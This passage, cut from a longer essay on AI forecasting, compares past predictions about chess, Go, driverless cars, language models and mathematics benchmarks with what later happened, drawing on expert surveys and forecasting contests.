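AlphaGo used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and looked ahead only along the promising lines. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, and its method was closer to what Dreyfus thought good players do. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had suggested something similar in 1961. In remarks that Muehlhauser reprints, he wondered whether people could design a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". He thought it might need a different type of machine, but AlphaGo's networks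 ran as software on digital computers.

### What companies promised about driverless cars

Companies put many of their forecasts about driverless cars on record with a date, so anyone can check them.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | What had happened by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people would ride in driverless cars within five years | Invited families near Phoenix rode with a safety driver on board |
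| August 2016 | Ford | A car without a steering wheel would carry ride-hailing customers in 2021 | Ford had no such car in service, and closed its driverless venture in 2022 |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis would run in big cities in 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise had postponed the launch |
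| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Over a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) would be on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none |

These misses are famous, so they are not a fair sample of predictions about driverless cars. But they come from firms that were building the cars and should have known most about them. The firms were also competing for investors and engineers, which gave them a reason to promise early dates whether or not they believed them. A promise that a company would make in either case has a likelihood ratio near 1.

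Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, came closest to keeping its promises. It opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline. Its forecast of ride volume was much further off. In March 2018 Waymo said that it would add up to 20,000 cars within a few years, enough for about a million trips a day. In 2026 it announced that it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report. That is about 71,000 a day, ten times as many as in May 2024 but 7% of the volume it described in 2018.

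### Driving somewhere and driving everywhere

Cars can now drive themselves in ordinary traffic, and driverless taxis are an everyday service in some places. Waymo operates in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites state regulator figures showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier. In China, Baidu's service Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October, according to company results reported in 杨 (2026), *百度Q3财报*, though that count seems to include cities where it is still testing.

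Waymo's service areas are still small. Bloomberg's estimates, cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026), add up to nearly 3,900 square kilometres across twelve metropolitan regions, about 0.04% of the land of the United States. That percentage makes the service look smaller than it is, because few people live on most of that land. Yet even in Los Angeles, riders could not take a Waymo to or from the main airport in November 2026.

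Tesla's reach is harder to measure. It claimed 10 million autonomous miles in December 2026, but Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it didn't make clear whether this included supervised miles. Its fleet had grown to over 1,300 vehicles, mostly in Texas and Florida, whereas Musk had predicted a million robotaxis by 2020. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register in mid-November, slightly more than Waymo's 1,321, but registered vehicles are not necessarily carrying passengers.

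Rare situations cause most of the trouble for driverless cars. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Nobody was hurt, but on 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over construction zones and ramp closures, and about 3,000 in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that in May Waymo suspended service in Georgia and Texas when its cars drove into flooded streets. Waymo had also made corrections for similar freeway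 incidents in May, before the ones in November.

Even so, Waymo's reported collisions in California fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, while its cars drove 18% further. The third-quarter rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters that Hubbard compares.

Hubbard's figures also help to explain why a demonstration says so little about a general service. Waymo's remote staff helped a car about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. If those stops fell at random, the chance of driving 100 miles without one would be

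e^(−0.49), or about 61%

In 2010 Google's team completed ten chosen routes of 100 miles each without the driver having to take over. A team whose car needed help as often as Waymo's cars do now could expect to complete ten such routes in about sixteen attempts. Yet at that rate, Waymo's cars stopped for help 161,824 times over the 33.3 million miles they drove in California that quarter. The comparison is loose, since a request for remote help differs from a driver taking over. Still, a company can show that its car can complete a set of chosen routes long before the car can operate without human help.

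### How much should early hype count?

Sceptics often dismiss new AI forecasts by pointing out that researchers in the 1960s wrongly expected human-level machines within a generation. For the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser read histories of the field and tracked down many of the original predictions.

He found that the optimism was real but that later writers exaggerate it. People still quote Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines could do "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. A 1970 article in Life quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". But Minsky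 did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Muehlhauser found that most early AI papers contained no forecast. He suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. If so, published predictions made the field look more optimistic than it was. A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists gives this some support. The most common answer, from 42% of those who answered, was that machines with adult human intelligence would take more than 50 years. Another 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 27% within 20 years. The 50 years ended in 2022, so more than half of those who answered were too optimistic.

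The more often experts have wrongly predicted a capability, the less informative their next prediction is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts predict a capability will arrive within ten years in 60% of the cases where it does and 20% of the cases where it doesn't. Their prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a 20% probability to 43%. If the record shows that they make such predictions in 50% of the cases where the capability doesn't arrive, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the prediction raises the probability only to 23%. The prediction would lower the probability below 20% only if experts predicted a capability less often when it was coming than when it wasn't. The objection "They said that in the sixties too" is therefore a reason to ignore a forecast and return to the starting probability, which has to be set by other evidence.

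Past failures justify discounting today's forecasts only if today's forecasters resemble the earlier ones. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts expected human-level machines in the medium term, in part because they had learned from the earlier failure. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that captured specialists' rules for narrow tasks. In 1984, researchers introduced the term "AI winter" to warn each other against promising too much. It would be odd to discount these researchers' forecasts because Simon had been too optimistic. It is more reasonable to discount Musk's forecasts about driverless cars based on his earlier ones, since he has kept making them about the same product.

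Muehlhauser also asked what he would have believed at the time. With fewer than 15 hours of study and mostly optimists to talk to, he thought he might well have shared their optimism. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have agreed with Shannon, who in the early 1960s thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off. Muehlhauser admits that hindsight may bias his guess. But Dreyfus's reasons were in print from 1965, and a reader who checked them would have learned more than one who merely discounted every forecast to allow for enthusiasm.

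### Were the sceptics right about practical uses?

Some people who doubt that AGI is near accept that AI has beaten expectations at games and tests. But they say that in paid work, such as driving or assembling goods, it has fallen short of what optimists predicted, as sceptics said it would. On this view, a run of surprising test scores is no reason to expect surprises in the economy.

Go fits the argument, and so do driverless cars up to about 2020. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, after spending billions of dollars. Chess does not fit, because it is a game and the sceptics were right about it for thirty years after Simon's deadline. Sceptics were also sometimes wrong about practical work. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found it hard to imagine how anyone could write rules for a left turn across oncoming traffic.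 Google's cars were making such turns within about six years. By 1986, eleven years before a computer beat the chess champion, an expert system that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser cites.

The argument also uses different standards for games and driving. People count a game as won when a machine first beats a champion, but count driving as solved only when cars can do it nearly everywhere. If the test is the first public service without a driver, Brin predicted five years and it took eight, a much smaller error than Simon's. If the test is widespread use, driving is still unsolved, and the sceptics have been right for longer.

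These cases support a narrower claim than the sceptics make. Forecasters go wrong when they assume that a general service will soon follow a first success. The delay is long when failures are dangerous and there are many rare situations to handle, and driving is an extreme example of both. The delay should be shorter when a person can easily check the results and discard the failures, as a programmer can by testing code.

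## Language models: what experts foresaw when asked, and what nobody asked

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists described its essays and answers as a shock. Machine-learning researchers had predicted dates for several of these abilities six years earlier, when they were surveyed. The essayist Scott Alexander wrote in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023 that nobody had predicted the AI revolution "except for the 352 experts who were asked to predict it." Their forecasts can be scored, but only on the abilities that the survey questions covered, and those questions left out some of what made language models important.

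### Thirty-two milestones

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 1,634 machine-learning researchers, of whom 352 responded (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They asked about human-level AI and about when machines would reach 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Each respondent saw a random selection of the milestones, so between 24 and 52 people answered the question about each one.

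Some respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. Others gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. The two versions produced different forecasts, even though a person who gives an event a 50% chance within ten years should also name the year ten years away as the 50% date. On the question about machines that beat people at every task, researchers who named years expected a wait from 2016 that was about 30% shorter. Grace and colleagues had no good evidence about which version was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

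This averaging explains why people quote different dates from the same survey. Alexander used only the answers from people who named years, which gave 2023 for the school essay, while the combined figure is 2026. The table gives both dates, Alexander's judgment of when the milestone was reached, and the forecast from a second survey in 2022.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast, years only | 2016 forecast, combined | Reached, according to Alexander | 2022 forecast |
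|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2024 | 2021 | 2025 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 | 2027 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | mid-2021 | 2022 | Not by June 2023 | 2027 |
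| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2019 | Not by June 2023 | 2024 |

### About right on average, wrong by subject

Alexander judged the 2016 forecasts "just right". By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later or were overdue. Only Angry Birds fell outside the range the experts were 90% sure of. A strict reading of his list gives eight late milestones instead of six, but three of those were late by a year or less.

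Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy, agreed in Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* that the 2016 forecasts were reasonably well calibrated. But she noted that progress had been slower than the experts expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming.

Both descriptions are accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a combined count. Five of the six milestones that were reached early involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing Python, answering two kinds of question and explaining a program's moves in a game. Of the five that were overdue in June 2023, three were games and one was laundry. The fifth, telephone banking, is a language task, so it is an exception to Cotra's pattern. If Grace had listed twenty language tasks and two games, researchers with the same beliefs would have looked far too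 cautious.

The even count was partly an accident of when Alexander graded the forecasts. All six early milestones had been forecast for 2026, and all the late ones for between 2020 and 2022. In June 2023, a forecast of 2026 could already have proved too late, but not yet too early.

There is also reason to doubt that the dates came from detailed knowledge. Among people who named years, the median answer for 15 of the 32 milestones was 2026, exactly ten years away. They included assembling any Lego set, imitating a Taylor Swift song and outrunning the best human runners over five kilometres, which have little in common as engineering problems. Researchers seem to have given ten years as a round number for anything that sounded moderately hard.

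Similarly, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. Seniority and number of citations did not predict the answer. If expertise were driving the forecasts, one would expect a larger difference between established researchers and the rest than between researchers who had studied on different continents.

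### The survey that events overtook

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and wording. About 740 researchers took part, of whom only 45 had answered in 2016. This time, according to Alexander, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came on time or late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did.

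AI had already reached some of the milestones before the survey began. The program Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 panel did not expect an AI poker champion until 2027. Respondents could have assumed that Grace would not ask about something already done, so the milestones that ChatGPT reached are a better test. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more milestones. The experts had expected those to take between four and ten years.

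The judges were generous. Two of the five milestones concerned factual questions, and Grace's wording required a system to find its answers on the internet. ChatGPT could not search the internet when it came out, and it also made things up. But even if the judges had dated all five milestones a year later, every forecast would still have been too late.

The experts also did badly at ranking the tasks. The correlation between the order in which they expected AI to master them and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Their forecasts therefore accounted for 1% to 4% of the variation (the correlation squared). The experts again expected AI to master Angry Birds first.

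Alexander suspected that researchers had picked a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. Someone who always says "about six years" for a hard but solvable problem will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the problem is solved in 2023, the first answer will look brilliant and the second foolish, even though the person had not learned or forgotten anything in between. In the 2022 survey, the median forecast was 2027, five years away, for 16 of the 32 milestones, and ten years away for another six. Across the whole list, the median forecast moved three years later over the six years between surveys, half the shift expected if the experts had always named the same number of years.

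This doesn't mean researchers ignored all news. Horowitz (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reported a separate survey from late 2019 in which forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier. But by 2022 researchers had much stronger evidence, because OpenAI had published GPT-3, the model family behind ChatGPT, two years before. In Clarke's terms, the 2022 forecasts were closer to a failure of nerve than to a failure of imagination, because many of the relevant facts had already been published.

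### How later panels moved their dates

In October 2023, fourteen months after the second survey and after the release of GPT-4, 2,778 researchers answered the third. On mostly identical questions, expected dates for human-level performance moved one to five decades earlier, according to AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads. Korzekwa, a co-author of the results, reports that the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The equivalent date for the automation of all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116.

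Grace published the fourth edition in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the 2024 survey, and the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, lists the year by which respondents to each edition gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task: 2061 in the 2016 edition, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. In the 2024 edition, the date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task, so the inconsistency that Grace found in 2016 had shrunk but not disappeared.

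The expected date hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved by twelve years in little more than a year. Anyone who read the 2022 figure as a considered judgment would have given it too much weight. The 2042 figure also needs care, because it was 21 months old when it was published and the researchers had not seen any model released in 2025 or 2026. Portfolio adds that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences where Grace finds her sample. The people best placed to know are therefore the most likely to be missing, as they were in nuclear physics after 1940.

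In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. She defends them by arguing that policy always rests on somebody's guess about the future, and that many fairly well-informed guesses are often better than a single unacknowledged one.

### What was not on the list

Grace kept almost the same wording from one survey to the next so that she could measure how opinion changed. As a result, the 2022 panel answered questions written in 2016, which Grace and her colleagues had developed by interviewing machine-learning researchers. The list of milestones shows what people in the field could imagine in 2016. It doesn't include drawing a picture from a written description, which several programs could do well by the summer of 2022. It also doesn't include a single model doing many of the listed language tasks without separate training for each,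 which is the change that made language models so widely useful.

In 2016, a company that wanted a program to sort complaints from compliments would collect thousands of labelled examples and train a network on them. To translate recipes, it would collect different examples and train again. GPT-3, which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), made this unnecessary for many tasks. OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, much of it from the internet. A user could then put a few solved examples and an unsolved one in the prompt, the text a model receives, and the model would continue the pattern.

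In few-shot learning, a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, given a list of countries with their capitals and then a country on its own, GPT-3 would supply the missing capital. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, so whatever it picks up from the examples affects only that prompt. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with no examples, one example, and as many as would fit, usually between ten and a hundred. With examples, the largest version answered nearly all two-digit additions correctly, although nobody had trained it specifically to add.

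A few items on Grace's list came close. In one, experts estimated when a system that had seen a single labelled photograph of a new object, such as a platypus, would recognise the object elsewhere. In another, they estimated when a program would write quicksort, a standard method of sorting, from a specification and several worked examples. Language models reached that second milestone by an unanticipated route. They had been trained on a great deal of public code, and quicksort is in many textbooks. The experts' date was too late partly because they were judging how hard it would be to work out the algorithm, while a language model only needed to have seen it in training.

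### Do abilities appear suddenly?

GPT-3 also raised a problem for anyone who forecasts from test scores. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' scores. Deep Ganguli and colleagues, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), wrote that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters, but particular skills may arrive abruptly. In their example, three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

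If this is right, it weakens an important source of warning, because scores that stay flat until the capability is one model away look the same whether or not it is coming.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from the way researchers score the test. Suppose that an answer has ten symbols, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that its errors are independent. If only a perfect answer earns a point, the score is

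p¹⁰

When p is 0.5, the score is 0.1%, so a model will probably score zero on a test of a hundred questions. The score is still only 3% when p is 0.7, but it reaches 35% at 0.9 and 90% at 0.99. The underlying skill improves steadily, while the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, and most of the jumps became gradual improvements. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model rated the correct option highest. Schaeffer's team also made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

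A defender of emergence can answer that people often care about the all-or-nothing score. An accountant, for example, has no use for a sum with nine digits right out of ten. Wei and colleagues had also noticed that on some tasks a finer measure improved while accuracy was still flat. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a forecaster could have seen the improvement beforehand, which greatly affects how strongly flat scores count against a future capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all-or-nothing scores are flat in 90% of cases where the next model will have a capability and in 97% of cases where it won't. Flat scores then lower a 20% probability only to about 19%. If a finer score is flat in 20% of the cases where the capability is coming and 85% of those where it isn't, flat scores lower the probability to under 6%.

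Later research has narrowed the dispute without ending it. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tests models performed no better than chance until their average prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. That counts against the view that every jump is a product of scoring. Rosie Zhao and colleagues suggested another explanation in 2025, after training small models many times from different random starting points. The share of runs that learned a skill rose gradually with model size. A developer who trains only one model of each size would see a sudden jump instead of this gradual rise.

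For a forecaster in 2026, flat scores therefore deserve weight only if the scoring gives credit for partial progress, and even then they aren't conclusive. A finer score is also useful only to people who already know which task to test. Nobody in 2016 was plotting how well language models learned from examples in a prompt, because nobody had thought to measure it.

### Extending the machines people knew

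Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that so few people thought of this because they tend to imagine future systems as better versions of present ones. Two earlier views of AI suited the systems of their time but missed what came next. In 2013, when software mostly followed explicit instructions, Frey and Osborne expected, in an influential economics paper, that computers would do best at jobs a programmer could break down into rules. By the later 2010s, the most successful systems were networks trained on labelled examples to tell cats from dogs or good loans from bad ones, and economists began to call AI a "prediction machine" and ask what would happen when prediction became cheap.

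Erdil's strongest evidence is a table of what AI could do, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in the Harvard Business Review in 2016. The table leaves out answering questions, reading comprehension, programming, mathematics and making images, which by 2025 were among the abilities people most associated with AI. Erdil concludes that anyone who extended the trends of 2016 would have missed all of them.

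Grace's survey from the same year shows that this goes too far if it is a claim about what experts could foresee. Her list included answering questions, programming and mathematics, and researchers expected machines to do the first two within about ten years. Both documents came from the same field, but Ng was describing what existing systems could do for a business, while Grace was asking about things they could not yet do. Someone who read only articles like Ng's would have found nothing about machines that write code, because those articles were about something else.

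Experts were even less likely to predict few-shot learning. Researchers published freely and their papers were easy to find, so if anyone had expected it, they would probably have said so and we would probably have heard. But before 2018 nobody had trained a language model large enough to show much of the ability, and nobody was asking about it. Suppose there was a 10% chance that anyone was in a position to foresee it, a 10% chance that such a person considered it, a 90% chance that they would then have said so, and a 90% chance that we would have heard. The chance of a known prediction is then under 1%, so the lack of one lowers a 20% probability that the ability would emerge only to 19.9%.

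Erdil proposes another way to forecast tasks that no machine can yet do, based on how hard they are. Judging by the human brain, about 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to perform any task people can do, and about 10²⁴ operations in total are enough to learn it by the age of thirty. Developers already have that much computing power but lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, and developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. Erdil assumes they are equally likely to succeed within each factor of ten in between. If that total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 factors, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model and gets about 10% for human-level AI by 2030, which he considers too low because developers can also make up for a worse method with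 more computing.

The equal weights are a guess, and a different guess would change the answer a lot. But the method doesn't depend on what anyone has predicted, and it fits the pattern in Grace's results. Erdil reasons that evolution has had much longer to perfect seeing and moving than abstract reasoning, so machines should overtake people at science before handling objects. A forecaster who had reasoned this way in 2016 would have predicted a later date for laundry and an earlier one for essays.

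### Letting the expert choose the task

A fixed list limits experts to tasks its author has thought of. Yudkowsky avoided this by letting the conference panellists pick the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. Their two answers, the dishwasher robot and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, both seem to have been right. The two years ran out around the end of 2018. In February 2019 OpenAI reported that its GPT-2 model scored about 71% on the schemas, and before the end of that year Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached about 90%.

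The Winograd forecast held, but with less than a year to spare. The panellist had not claimed that machines would struggle with such sentences for a long time, a claim that would have proved wrong almost immediately. The dishwasher forecast held by a much wider margin, which fits the slow progress in robotics. Two answers are too few to show that experts are reliable over two years, but they suggest that asking about a definite task with a short deadline brings out knowledge that the panel's general talk about AGI had not.

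Even this question can miss tasks that nobody thinks of. Panellists can name only tasks that come to mind, usually ones that present machines do badly. Nobody on the panel said that machines would never learn a new task from a few lines of text. If someone had asked them directly whether a machine could do this, they might have called it impossible or started to work out how it could be done.

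## Mathematics: low forecasts that failed, from the MATH benchmark to the olympiad gold medal

Many researchers in Grace's surveys seem to have picked a round number of years, and they were not paid for accuracy. In 2021 and 2022, the organisers of two forecasting contests did pay for accuracy, and they asked participants to spread probabilities over possible scores and dates. Both contests included mathematics, and in both, participants gave low probabilities to results that AI systems soon reached.

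### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned the first contest in August 2021. It ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reviews the first results.

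Two of the benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning. MATH consists of problems from contests for strong American high-school students, and the system has to produce the answer itself. Computer-science undergraduates who had an hour to solve 20 of the problems by hand got between 40% and 90% right. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, from high school to professional level. Planned Obsolescence notes that when MMLU came out in 2020, most models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-3 got 44%. For the other two benchmarks, systems had to recognise actions in short videos and classify pictures altered to fool them.

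Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four dates, with more money for the later ones. That came to about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 per forecast. Contests like this usually pay by a proper scoring rule, under which people do best by stating what they really believe. A simple rule of this kind charges a forecaster (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes that the probability is q then expects to pay

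q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is smallest when p equals q, so shading a forecast up or down only costs money.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. If the four results had been independent, well-calibrated forecasters would have missed at least twice only about 5% of the time. But the same advances in language models helped with both tests, so the two misses are closer to one mistake than to two. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions, which made forecasters look surer than they were. The forecasters slightly overestimated performance on altered pictures.

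### One paper, a day before the deadline

The whole jump on MATH came from one paper, Google's description of a language model called Minerva. Planned Obsolescence dates the paper to 29 June 2022, the day before the deadline, though Steinhardt says it was released on the day of the deadline. Until then, the best published score had stayed at about 7% since the benchmark came out. Google had further trained a large language model on text full of mathematics. Minerva wrote out its working step by step, attempted each problem many times and gave the answer that came up most often.

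If Google had published Minerva two days later, the official result for June 2022 would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been a little too high. The timing was luck, but it does not explain the errors in the forecasts for later years. The contest's forecasters had expected 21% in June 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Minerva almost reached the 2025 figure three years early.

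Steinhardt's own expectations were even further off. In 2021 he wrote that he was surprised anyone expected 52% by 2025, and that he was not sure even the top of his own range would have included 50%. He thought most machine-learning researchers expected slower progress than he did, but they had not recorded any forecasts, so nobody can check whether he was right.

MATH's creators gave a reason for expecting slow progress. They found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and wrote that if the trend continued, large gains would need better algorithms and not just larger models. Minerva does not clearly refute this conditional claim, because Google used a large model but also changed the training data and the way the model answered. A reader in 2021 could have accepted the claim and still expected rapid progress, because researchers had barely started trying other methods on the benchmark.

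One reader of Steinhardt's review argued roughly that few people had tried MATH when the contest opened, so a careful forecaster should have allowed for a wide range of scores and given a score of 80% more than a 5% chance. He pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, on which the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. He admitted that he was arguing with hindsight. He also suggested collecting the histories of many benchmarks, because one example is a poor guide to how often scores rise that quickly.

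Steinhardt considered whether he had hired bad forecasters or paid them too little. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Its members could enter any range they liked. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they gave only about a one-in-four chance to a higher score in 2026.

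### Steinhardt tries again

In July 2022, after these misses, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports the results. The best system scored 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had expected slightly more. On MMLU, GPT-4 had the best score, 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Both results were close to the middle of his range. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than he did.

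He had also published his reasoning, which listed ways to raise the MATH score, such as training on more mathematics and improving how a model writes out its steps, and estimated how many points each might add. He found it easy to imagine a combined gain of 14 points. The actual gain was about 19, achieved by OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-4 to write solutions in clearly separated steps. Steinhardt had named most of the sources of improvement, but he had forgotten that larger models usually also learn from more data. He noted that two successful forecasts are not much of a track record.

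Hypermind's forecasters did badly on MMLU again, although they had an extra month and could have read his post. Their median forecast when he wrote it was 72.5%, but he had pointed out that just combining the strengths of two published systems would give 74.2%. This was a failure of nerve in Clarke's sense, because anyone could have done the calculation.

In 2022, Steinhardt thought AI experts were worse forecasters than Hypermind's generalists, but a year later the experts looked better. He suggested that the experts he first had in mind had only been talking informally in hallways, while the later ones gave numbers and had some money at stake. Experts who agree to register forecasts may also be better forecasters than those who don't.

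One commenter on the 2023 review wrote that he had not forecast the MMLU question because he had seen GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Another reader complained that a forecasting contest should want inside information, and others replied that the commenter had a duty to the company that had trusted him with it. He was right to stay out, but it meant that the crowd's low forecast came from people who had not seen the result.

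### The tournament of 2022

The second, much larger contest was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, along with many shorter-range developments. About half were superforecasters and half were experts. They forecast first alone, then in teams within their own group, and then in mixed teams where each group could try to persuade the other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that some of the prize money rewarded accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. The Institute also rewarded people for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

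By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of its 172 questions. It scored the forecasts on those questions in a report, which *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises. The questions included the scores models would reach on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems achieved.

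| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. These numbers make both groups look far worse than they were, because better language models raised all the scores together. The gap between the groups is more informative, since the experts gave each outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did.

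Steinhardt found that the superforecasters' first forecasts in the tournament for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of only 55%. Minerva had just passed 50%, but its paper came out close to the deadline for first forecasts, and many superforecasters evidently hadn't taken it into account. They raised their forecasts later. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress, so some teams knew of the warning but still didn't raise their forecasts enough.

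Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reprints an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. Many superforecasters he talked to suspected that recent progress was more of the hype that had led to disappointment before. They had good reason to distrust enthusiastic predictions, but they could have checked Minerva's score, which was a measurement.

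Participants also greatly underestimated how much developers would spend. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. A leaked estimate put the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at $63 million. According to Planned Obsolescence, the superforecasters and the experts both thought that even in 2030 the most expensive run would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. A reader who checked the details found that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion. Anyone who expected such small budgets would naturally expect smaller improvements in the models.

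### What a 2.3% chance of gold meant

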